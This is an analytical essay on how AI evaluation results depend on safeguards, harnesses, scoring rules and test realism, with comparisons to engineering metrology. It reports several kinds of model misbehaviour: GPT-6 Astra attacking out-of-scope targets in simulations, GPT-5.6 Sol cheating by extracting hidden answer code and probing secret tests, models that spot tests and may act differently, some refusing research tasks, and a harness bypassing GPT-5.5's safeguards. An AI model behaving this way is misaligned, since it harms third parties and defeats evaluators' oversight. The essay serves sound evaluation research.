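Evaluators can also switch some safeguards off. According to OpenAI, when AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it disabled the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests about hacking, to measure the underlying capability. Results from such a test are relevant to people who get around the filters or have special access. They don't describe the public product, which might have blocked the same actions. A low score with the filters on also doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

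When another model answers the blocked requests, as with Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis labels the score "with fallback". If the filters block a share q of the questions, the main model solves a share A of the rest, and the fallback model solves a share B of the blocked ones, then

score with fallback = (1 − q) × A + q × B

Suppose q is 10%, A is 80% and B is 60%. The product scores 78% with its fallback. If the evaluator counts blocked questions as failures, the score is 72%, which describes the product without a fallback. If the evaluator leaves blocked questions out, the score is 80%, which describes the main model only on questions that the filters let through. None of these scores measures how well the main model would do on the blocked questions.

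The fallback model produces about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens, but it may answer a different share of the questions because answers vary in length. On a biology or cybersecurity benchmark, where the filters block more, its answers could account for much of the score. In a safety test, the evaluator also needs to examine the fallback model's answers, because users receive them too.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulated tests

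In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets without permission in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assigned scope, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

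The 29.2% therefore does not estimate how often the public version of Astra would do this, because the classifiers might stop some attempts and most users' tasks offer no similar opportunity. The difference between the models is more informative, provided Sol ran in the same simulation with its classifiers in the same state.

OpenAI's own simulation ranked the two models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the simulation recorded 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may cause less trouble over a wide range of tasks but more in one particular situation. In OpenAI's simulation,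 for example, Astra had fewer flags overall but searched for login credentials more often than Sol. Neither test therefore supports the broad claim that Astra behaves better than Sol.

### When a model recognises the test

If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, a good safety score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* while testing whether models would sabotage safety research. They tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5, each playing a research assistant inside an AI company.

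Souly and colleagues started from Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls. Petri's simulations often contained suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. To make them more realistic, the researchers inspected the requests that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, sends to the model. They then built a simulation with similar tools and context handling, and gave it a detailed system prompt.

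They checked the result against records of AISI staff using Claude Code. They summarised the tasks in those records and ran them again in the simulation, so they had real and simulated versions of similar work. If a model can tell these apart, something in the simulated environment must be revealing that it is a test. If the model recognises only the sabotage scenarios as tests, the task is more likely to be the cause.

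The models had to either pick out the test from a pair of transcripts or say whether a conversation they had just been shown was a test. On ordinary tasks, the most accurate model identified the test in 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet 4.5 judged the original Petri version more test-like than the new one in 74% of comparisons. But every model that compared transcripts could still distinguish the sabotage scenarios from the real records. The models often cited the high stakes and sensitive subject matter, which better tools wouldn't change.

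Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned a possible test without being asked. With reasoning turned on, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and the Opus 4.5 snapshot in 17.1%. Without reasoning, the figures were 26.5% and 12.7%. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning, so this result isn't comparable with the Claude figures.

These rates also depend on a feature of the harness that lets the model playing the user go back to an earlier point and try again if the tested model refuses or suspects a test. Counting only the last attempt therefore gives a lower rate than averaging over all attempts, so Souly and colleagues report separate results for the last attempt, any attempt and the average.

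No model had a confirmed case of sabotage. However, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused the research tasks, and a model cannot sabotage a task it refuses. The lack of confirmed sabotage is therefore based on fewer completed tasks for these two models than for GPT-5, which refused much less often.

### Comparing models that recognise tests at different rates

Suppose that a model recognises the test in a share a of runs. It misbehaves at rate r₁ in those runs and at rate r₀ in the others. Then

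measured rate = (1 − a) × r₀ + a × r₁

If the two rates are equal, recognising the test makes no difference. At the other extreme, if a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, r₁ is zero and r₀ is the measured rate divided by (1 − a). Suppose two such models each misbehave in 10% of runs, and their values of a are the 36.3% and 17.1% from AISI's study. In runs where they don't recognise the test, the first would misbehave 15.7% of the time and the second 12.1%, although their published scores are the same.

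If neither model misbehaves, the runs of the one that recognises more tests may provide less evidence. In this extreme case, about 64 of its 100 clean runs would be informative, compared with about 83 for the other model. After n informative clean runs, a true misbehaviour rate as high as about 3/n is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, so the upper limits are 4.7% and 3.6%.

The real value of a is unknown. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and Souly and colleagues saw models raise the possibility of a test and then continue as if the situation were real. Recognising a test also doesn't always change a model's behaviour. OpenAI describes an experiment by Apollo, an outside evaluator, in which GPT-5.5 had reason to believe that high scores might block its deployment. The model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was an alignment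 test in 52% of samples, compared with 0% in a comparison condition, but it still answered almost every question correctly. OpenAI's system card for Astra distinguishes reasoning about being graded or monitored from "oversight gaming", where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

If one model recognises the test more often than another, a comparison of their safety scores needs evidence that this doesn't affect behaviour. Comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is a start, but models may mention it more in the most tempting scenarios. Running the same scenarios at several levels of realism would be a better way to see whether either model's behaviour changes. Evaluators needn't remove every cue that suggests a test. Souly and colleagues point out that a high-stakes task could also make a model suspect a test in real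 use, and its behaviour under suspicion would then be part of its behaviour in deployment.

### What a safety result has to state

A reader needs to know at least the following:

- The system prompt, along with any instructions to a model that plays the user. When AISI removed instructions that pushed the simulated user to look for misalignment, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 and rose slightly for Opus 4.5.
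- The tools and permissions, including what the evaluator told the model about its limits. In the July tests, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with live internet access, and AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 runs. The agents hadn't been told how they could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.
- The state of each safeguard, and the name of any fallback model with the share of requests it answered.
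- The exact checkpoint, confirmed from the records of the run. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- The realism checks, including what real usage the evaluator compared the test with, how often the model mentioned a test, and whether the evaluator could read its reasoning.
- The handling of refusals, including how often the harness asked again. When AISI's harness kept reminding models to finish a task they had declined, some complied after two or three rounds.

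## Should all models be tested in one setup, or each in its best?

An evaluator comparing the capabilities of several models can run them all in the same harness with the same budget, or look for the setup in which each model does best.

A shared setup makes the result easier to interpret. If two models have the same tasks, tools and budget, a developer can't raise its model's score by putting more engineers to work on the harness, the software around the model. ARC Prize originally allowed no custom harnesses on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard because, The Decoder reports, it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model and not that of the people who had built a system for the task. ARC Prize also tries to give every test-taker, human or AI, the same information.

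The case for separate setups is that a shared harness can hide what a model can do. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the history of a long run, so a harness without this feature would make the model look weaker than it is. In a risk assessment, that result would be falsely reassuring, because an attacker can use any harness. Experts at AISI used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to build a harness that repeated, at every turn, a trick for bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards. A test with simpler prompts could have made the safeguards look stronger than they were.

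### The same harness can suit one model better

When METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, replaced its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in the old program, Vivaria, and the new one, Inspect (METR, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while Anthropic's three Claude models showed no significant difference. Either program would have been a reasonable shared setup, but the choice would have slightly shifted the comparison between the two companies' models.

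Even a minimal harness can favour some models over others. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model writes, which favours models that take good notes over models that rely on private reasoning. ARC Prize defends this by arguing that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. That is a good reason to want scores from this harness, but it doesn't show that the harness suits today's models equally well.

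Keeping the same harness for several years may not be practical. When METR updated its series in January 2026, it didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, partly because running them would have required major changes to the software that handles tool calls.

### A best score is only the best so far

An evaluator can report the best setup they tried, but can't be sure it is the best one possible. Even a score that has stopped rising with a larger token budget may be only a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better harness might still raise it.

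As with fine-tuning, the evaluator should keep the questions used for tuning out of the final test. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of government AI institutes), suggests using two to five questions to explore, 70–80% to tune the setup, and 20–30% for the reported score. A smaller final test makes the score less precise. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the final test would have 40 to 59. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error would be between 6.5 and 8 points, compared with 3.6 for the full set. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in each set matters more.

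### Three published positions

OpenAI's playbook from May 2026 matches the setup to the claim:

| Claim | Setup | What the report should add |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | Why this setup is a fair stand-in for such a user |
| One model does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, in one shared harness or a set of standard ones chosen in advance | The known limitations of the shared setup |
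| Safeguards hold against an attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The attack method and the effort allowed |

If an evaluator compares two models in different, separately tuned setups, OpenAI wants the report to call this a comparison of systems.

OpenAI sells models, so it has an interest in these rules. Its example of a shared coding harness is its own open-source Codex, and it asks evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run them in Codex at least once. Its models would also tend to score higher if evaluators stopped using stripped-down harnesses, as happened on ARC-AGI-3. But the argument about capability claims doesn't depend on who makes it, and the advice to attack safeguards as hard as possible could make OpenAI's own products look worse.

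In its guide, the international network separates how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them. It says scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. How far to standardise prompts and settings depends on the aim, because a prompt that works badly with a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The guide leaves agentic tests, in which a model uses tools over many steps, to other documents. Harnesses matter most in those tests, so the guide doesn't settle the hardest part of the dispute.

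In OpenAI's terms, ARC Prize's Standard harness results support a controlled comparison, and its Provider Adapter results come closer to a capability claim. The positions are therefore compatible in principle, but they leave open which number belongs in a headline.

### How METR's time horizon works

METR has tried since March 2025 to keep one series of results comparable while models, tasks and software change. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. This length measures the task's difficulty, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

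The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates how long each one takes a person, mostly by paying skilled professionals to do it. It then runs the model on every task and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on half of its attempts at 4-hour tasks, 80% at 1-hour tasks, and 20% at 16-hour tasks.

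METR adapts the harness to the model, although OpenAI cites its series as a good example of a fixed setup. METR tries each new model on a small set of development tasks, chooses a harness such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and corrects failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set, and afterwards checks whether the token limit was too tight. METR keeps the tasks, the scoring, the curve and the procedure for choosing a harness the same, but the harness itself may differ, so a model's place in the series depends partly on how well METR's staff chose.

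### Rerunning old models on new tasks

As models improve, they solve nearly all of a fixed set of tasks, so the set stops distinguishing between them. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed 15 old tasks and revised 53, many of them because the description was confusing or the task was easy to cheat on.

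Results from different task collections aren't comparable, so METR reran 14 of the 33 models in the old series on the new collection. The rest were no longer available or had been too weak for their time to affect the trend. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon was therefore 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times as long on the new ones. Comparing GPT-5's new result with GPT-4's old one would give a ratio of 25, which is wrong for both collections.

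The estimated speed of progress also changed, with the horizon's doubling time for models released since 2023 falling from 165 days to 131. METR considers the new collection an improvement but says it probably measures a slightly different quantity. The estimated trend since 2019 still depends partly on the old tasks, because METR had to use old results for the earliest models.

According to METR, the changes came mostly from the new tasks and random variation, and only slightly from the move from Vivaria to Inspect. It could check this because it had changed the tasks and the software separately for some models. On the old tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 in Inspect. On the new tasks, the two were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. So two harnesses that give similar results on one set of tasks may not do so on another.

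METR changed the series again in its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs, none of which they found useful. Such tasks bring human judgement into a series that had relied on automatic scoring, so connecting new results to old ones will require models tested on both kinds of task.

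### One method, unequal errors

An error in the analysis can affect models differently even when they all get the same analysis. Until March 2026, METR's software unintentionally penalized steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds on most tasks in the collection, and a shallower curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length. The error therefore made strong models' horizons too long and tended to make weak models' horizons too short. When METR (2026) removed the penalty, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. The January doubling times predate this correction, so they are probably a little too short.

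METR also examined other choices in the analysis, mainly for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. In one test, METR altered Opus's record to show no failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Removing the few failures on easy tasks had allowed the curve to drop more steeply.

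The selection of tasks matters more. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over 7 hours, compared with a change of 5 to 10% for most other models. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects Opus is unusually good at the optimisation problems among them. METR has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. It says uncertainty about the selection of tasks alone often makes a model's horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

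Using a fixed set of tasks also doesn't make up for differences in training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that a developer could buy or generate practice material for the kinds of task that METR uses. METR has so few tasks in the relevant range that one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post doesn't accuse developers of training on such tasks to improve their METR results, since they have commercial reasons to do so anyway.

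Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, a constant doubling time wouldn't necessarily mean that models improve at a constant rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

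### How to score a model that cheats

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness.

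METR calculated Sol's time horizon from the same runs under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | When the result would be right | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | Sol would have failed these attempts without cheating | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | Sol would have done as well on these attempts as on similar ones where it didn't cheat | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
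| Count as success | Sol would have succeeded on these attempts without cheating | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The rule also affects Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At over 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. A reader can't correct for this with a fixed multiplier, because the effect depends on how often a model cheats and on which tasks. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers excluded the successes that came from cheating, whereas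 Sol's estimate changes by a factor of at least 24.

A fair comparison requires using one rule for every model, as the international network recommends, but the result still depends on the setup. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. METR could read Sol's raw reasoning, and an evaluator who can do this for one model but not another may catch more of the first model's cheating. The most direct remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, so that evaluators can measure what the model does without the loophole instead of guessing.

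METR instead based its overall judgement of Sol on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which led it to believe that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it didn't change any conclusions as a result.

### Several harnesses chosen in advance

Using a fixed set of standard harnesses, as OpenAI suggests, reduces the risk that one unlucky choice of harness decides a comparison. If the set is chosen in advance, evaluators also can't look at the results and then pick the harness that favours the model they prefer.

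The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to combine the results. In the earlier comparison on 63 command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 36 in OpenHands and 19 in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. Taking each model's better result gives 36 for Claude and 38 for GPT, which is close to a tie. Averaging the two harnesses gives 27.5 for Claude and 34.5 for GPT.

Someone still has to choose the set of harnesses, and a different set could produce a different winner. Keeping each model's best result also favours models whose scores vary a lot, whether because of the harness or luck. Testing in four harnesses costs roughly four times as much as testing in one, so evaluators with a fixed budget would have to run fewer tasks or fewer repeats.

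### A fixed score beside a tuned one

ARC Prize's two columns let readers see how much a model's result depends on its setup. Computer benchmarks have long used a similar pair, called base and peak scores. Readers can be more confident in a model's lead if it holds in both columns.

The tuned score still depends on who did the tuning and how much they did. ARC Prize's adapter uses features that a provider has already built, so a provider that hasn't built any gains nothing from it, however good its model is. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run its own code. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and doesn't compare them with the results of its human testers, who had no such tools. Two scores therefore cover only two of the possible setups, and a company can still quote only the higher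 one in a press release.

### Equal effort for every model

An evaluator could instead allow separate setups but spend the same effort on finding each one, because unequal effort can create a lead. Suppose two models are equally good, and either model's true score varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of 5 prompts will typically score about 4.7 points above the average prompt, and the best of 20 about 7.5 points above it. A model whose evaluator tried 20 prompts would lead by almost 3 points over one whose evaluator tried 5. Testing on different questions from those used to choose the prompts wouldn't remove this lead, because the better prompt raises the model's true score.

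Evaluators can easily try the same number of prompts on each model, but that number is a poor measure of effort. An evaluator who has used one developer's models for years will make better guesses about what works with them. Developers can also give evaluators different amounts of help. OpenAI shares advice with evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and it gave METR a guide to setting up Codex for the test of Sol. If another developer offers no such guide, the same number of working hours may achieve less with its model. The international network asks evaluators to record every change they try, why they tried it and how it affected the result. This record at least lets readers see whether one model received much more attention.

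### Score against cost

An evaluator can plot scores over a range of costs instead of choosing one budget for every model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each result against the cost per task and connects the points for the same model at different reasoning levels. Readers can see which model does best at the amount they are willing to spend, even if another model leads at a higher cost.

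Each curve still applies to only one harness. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices, so a price cut would move a model's curve even if the model hadn't changed. A more expensive setting also isn't always more thorough. Astra's best run in the Standard harness used maximum reasoning effort and was also its cheapest there.

For tasks that someone can attempt repeatedly, OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, this is

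expected cost per success = c / p

A setup that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. One that costs $150 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $300 per success, so the setup with the much lower score is cheaper per success. This matters for judging attacks, because an attacker may be able to afford many failed attempts.

The formula works if every attempt has the same chance of success and someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Averages over many different tasks often break the first condition. METR found that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around GPT-5's time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Paying for more attempts might never produce a success on the tasks it always failed, even though an average success rate near 50% would suggest that two attempts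 are usually enough.

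## Where do comparisons with engineering measurement hold, and where do they fail?

Materials engineers also have to compare results from different machines, laboratories and years. They agreed on test conditions and a vocabulary long before anyone tested a language model, and writers on AI evaluation often borrow both. The standard dictionary of metrology, the science of measurement, is the JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012). The JCGM is a joint committee of international organisations, including the standards body ISO.

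### How a tensile test works

In a tensile test, a machine pulls a metal bar until it breaks and records the force and the stretch. ISO's *Metallic materials* (2019) sets out the method at room temperature and defines the properties that a laboratory can determine with it. One of them is tensile strength:

tensile strength = greatest force / original cross-sectional area

A round metal bar 10 mm across has a cross-sectional area of 78.5 mm². If it withstands at most 39,300 newtons, its strength is about 500 newtons per mm². If the laboratory measures the area 1% too small, the result rises to about 505. ZwickRoell, a maker of testing machines, lists mismeasuring the area among the common errors and adds that cutting out the specimen can harden the metal and change its behaviour.

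A measurand is the quantity that someone intends to measure. ISO's *Measurement uncertainties in mechanical tests on metallic materials* tells laboratories to define it before they list the sources of uncertainty, because one tensile test can measure several quantities. One of these is percentage elongation, the percentage by which a marked length of the bar has grown when the bar breaks. Suppose a bar stretches evenly by 20% and by a further 5 mm close to the break. The elongation is 30% over a marked length of 50 mm, but 32.5% over 40 mm. Both figures are correct, so an elongation means little without the marked length. ZwickRoell notes that ISO's tensile-testing standard and its American counterpart, ASTM E8, differ in specimen geometry and in how laboratories measure the specimen's dimensions, so a careful report names the standard as well as the result.

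NPL's *Test method review*, from the UK's national measurement laboratory, covers other conditions that matter: how the machine grips the bar, whether it pulls straight, and how fast it pulls. Many metals appear stronger when the machine pulls faster. According to Instron (2016), another maker of testing machines, the recommended ISO method allows two ways to control the speed. The laboratory can measure the stretch of the bar itself and adjust the machine continuously, or it can move the crosshead, the beam that pulls the bar, at a constant speed. With the second method, the bar may stretch at a somewhat different rate from the one the crosshead setting implies. Reasoning effort in an AI test is also a setting, and it may not determine exactly how much the model reasons.

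### The same terms in an AI test

Most of the metrological terms have a counterpart in AI evaluation:

| Term | Tensile test | AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Measurand: the quantity someone intends to measure | The tensile strength of a given steel at room temperature | The share of given tasks that a checkpoint solves with a stated harness and budget |
| Repeatability: agreement between results from the same procedure, people, equipment and place within a short time | One laboratory pulls several bars from the same plate in an afternoon | One evaluator reruns the same configuration |
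| Intermediate precision: agreement over a longer period, when some conditions may change | The laboratory tests the plate again next year, with a new operator | The evaluator tests again after a software update |
| Reproducibility: agreement between different places, people and equipment | Several laboratories test bars from the same plate | Several evaluators test the same checkpoint with their own software |
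| Calibration: relating an instrument's readings to known standards | The laboratory checks the machine's force readings against known forces | No full equivalent |
| Definitional uncertainty: what remains uncertain because the measurand's description is incomplete | "Elongation" without the marked length | A score without the harness |

A test can be repeatable without being reproducible. An evaluator may get nearly the same score in ten consecutive runs, while a colleague elsewhere, using a different harness, gets scores that are just as consistent but differ from the evaluator's.

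Definitional uncertainty explains why more runs can't settle such a disagreement. JCGM describes it as the smallest uncertainty that anyone can achieve in practice for a given measurand. Take "GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified", a description that leaves out the harness. Epoch AI found that the harness moved this score by up to 11 points. If every value in an 11-point range is equally likely, the standard deviation is 11/√12, or about 3.2 points. Suppose that a single run also has a random error of 1.5 points. Independent errors combine as squares:

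one run: √(3.2² + 1.5²) ≈ 3.5 points

average of ten runs: √(3.2² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.2 points

Ten times the work reduces the uncertainty by less than a tenth. If the evaluator instead names the harness, a single run is uncertain by only 1.5 points, but the claim then covers only that harness.

Calibration is harder to apply to AI evaluation. JCGM defines it as two steps. The first compares an instrument's readings with standards whose values are known, and the second uses the relation between them to turn later readings into results. An evaluator can do something like this for a scoring program by giving it answers that experts have already marked. But the evaluator has nothing to calibrate the whole test against, because no reference model exists whose true coding ability is known.

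### What computer benchmarks publish

Tests of computer speed resemble AI evaluations more closely than tests of steel do, because their results also depend on software that the tester can tune. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), an industry consortium, publishes a widely used set of tests for processors, SPEC CPU 2017. The computer runs a collection of programs, and the score is based on its running times relative to those of a reference machine. Testers have to compile the programs from source code into machine instructions, and the compiler settings can change the speed considerably.

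SPEC therefore defines two scores. For the base score, the tester must use the same compiler settings for all programs in the same language. For the peak score, which is optional, the tester can tune the settings for each program. Published results come with a detailed list of the hardware, software and settings.

The base score lets each manufacturer choose its own compiler and settings but limits how closely it can tailor those settings to individual programs. An AI benchmark could similarly let each developer choose a harness but require the same harness and prompt for every task. This would allow more tuning than a single shared harness, but it would prevent developers from using a special prompt on only the tasks where it helps.

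MLPerf, a set of tests from the industry group MLCommons, measures how fast computers train and run AI models. In its closed division, entrants must use a model equivalent to the reference model, so that differences in speed come from the hardware and the software that runs the model. The open division, which MLCommons lists separately, lets entrants change the model. The training tests measure the time needed to reach a set level of quality, which stops entrants from gaining speed by accepting a worse model. AI evaluators could similarly fix a success rate and compare how much each model costs to reach it.

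These examples show that an industry can publish a restricted and a freer result side by side for years. But MLPerf and SPEC measure time, and a second is the same length in either division. AI evaluators lack such a unit, because a benchmark score of 60% has no fixed meaning outside its test.

### Apollo Research's comparison with aircraft

*We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (Apollo Research, 2024) compares AI evaluation with engineering tests. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to check how the material wears, and they test aircraft materials for fatigue at different temperatures and humidities. The article describes AI tests as far less dependable, citing research in which changes to a prompt's format moved some open models' accuracy by up to 76 points. It also reports that on the MMLU benchmark, Google's Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4 with one way of combining answers and lost to it with another.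 Days later, Microsoft put GPT-4 slightly ahead again with a new prompting method.

Apollo Research compares AI evaluation today with early aviation, when pioneers mainly wanted aircraft to fly reliably. Between about 1920 and 1950, governments and companies began to agree on basic standards, and from about 1960 regulators backed detailed rules with statistics. Apollo argues that a mature science of evaluation should establish how much of a system's possible input a test covers, how well today's results predict future systems, and perhaps that a bad outcome has a probability below 1 in 10,000 in normal use.

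To support that last claim with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a bad outcome. The trials would also have to be a fair sample of normal use, which is harder to arrange than running that many trials.

Readers of the post objected to the comparison. One pointed out that aviation mostly needs assurance that an aircraft can do something, such as fly a certain distance safely, and nobody needs to know the distance it could never exceed. Tests for dangerous abilities often do need to establish such a limit, because their purpose is to find out what nobody could get a model to do.

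Another reader argued that aircraft are safe because engineers know the conditions an aircraft will meet, design for those conditions, and keep the aircraft within them. A handful of variables, such as temperature, pressure and speed, describe most of the conditions that matter for an aircraft, but people use language models in situations that differ in a great many ways. The reader suggested controlling where AI systems operate and collecting evidence for those settings. The reader also thought that a demonstration is often enough for policy, because one setup in which a model does something dangerous proves that the model is capable of it.

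One of the post's authors replied that evaluators need both demonstrations and some idea of the upper limit. Even if a tester says that finding nothing proves nothing, other people will take the result as reassurance, especially when a model's release depends on it. For aircraft, the author said, a sensible guarantee would be about how often a wing material fails within a certain temperature range. AI systems vary in more ways, but the author thought evaluators should still try to capture most of the variation, though they may find they can't.

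The reply about reassurance is convincing, since negative results already contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The reply about wings is only partly convincing. A failure rate within stated conditions is useful to a company that limits a model to a few tools and tasks. It is much less useful against misuse, because an attacker, unlike weather, looks for the conditions in which the safeguards fail. Safe ratings are a better engineering model for misuse, because they give the number of minutes that a safe resists skilled attackers with specified tools.

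Engineers also face more combinations of conditions than they can test. Five conditions with ten settings each give 100,000 combinations, but engineers can skip most of them because a metal's strength usually changes smoothly with temperature, so they can use tests at 20 °C and 40 °C to estimate its strength at 30 °C. Thirty yes-or-no choices in an AI deployment give more than a billion combinations, and a small change of wording can sometimes alter the result abruptly. Evaluators therefore have much less reason to trust estimates for the combinations they skipped.

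### A model family is not a batch of steel

A tensile test on steel destroys the bar being tested, so the result is useful only because the remaining steel resembles that bar. AI evaluators have an advantage here because they can copy a checkpoint exactly and test it thousands of times without wearing it out. Two laboratories with the same weights therefore have specimens more alike than any two steel bars.

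A steelmaker's bars come from one process, so a laboratory can test a few at random and infer something about the rest. The same inference is harder to make for a model family, because its members aren't sampled at random and differ in size and training by design. They can also react differently to the same treatment, as the three Qwen3 models did after identical fine-tuning.

### No formula converts between harnesses

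JCGM gives the example of a steel rod in a room at 23 °C when the measurand is its length at 20 °C. The engineer doesn't have to cool the room. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree, so for a rod one metre long

correction = 1,000 mm × 0.000012 × 3 = 0.036 mm

and the same expansion rate works for every rod of that steel. A harness correction would require an equally stable number for every model, but the gain from a harness depends on the model and, as METR found with o3, on the tasks.

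Engineers don't always have a formula for converting between measurements either. The Rockwell C hardness test presses a diamond cone into a metal and derives a number from the depth of the dent. The procedure defines this number, and JCGM says that such quantities have only empirical relations with others. Engineers convert between hardness scales with published tables, which apply to particular groups of metals. AI evaluators could produce similar tables for two harnesses by running many models in both. They would then have to check whether a new model behaves like the ones in the table, which it may not if it uses tools or memory in a new way.

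### When makers train for the test

Steelmakers can design their products for the tensile test without making the result misleading, because a bar that withstands 500 newtons per mm² is that strong. A benchmark usually contains a small sample of tasks that represents a much larger set. Training on similar questions can improve results on the sample more than on the rest, and published questions can end up in a later model's training data. Using a benchmark can therefore make its later results less reliable, whereas testing one steel bar doesn't change how the next one behaves.

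Engineering tests that rely on a sample have the same problem. SPEC's test programs stand in for all the other programs that people run. In 2024, SPEC marked more than 2,600 published results as non-compliant because an Intel compiler had sped up one test program with an optimisation that was based on advance knowledge of that program and would rarely help other software. SPEC's rules forbid such narrow optimisations, but they didn't prevent these results from being published. A rule against training for a benchmark would be harder to enforce, because investigators can't find such an optimisation in a model's weights the way they can in a compiler.

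### When the object reacts to the test

Measuring something can change it. JCGM mentions a voltmeter that draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery it is measuring. An engineer can work out the undisturbed voltage from the two internal resistances:

true voltage = reading × (1 + battery resistance / voltmeter resistance)

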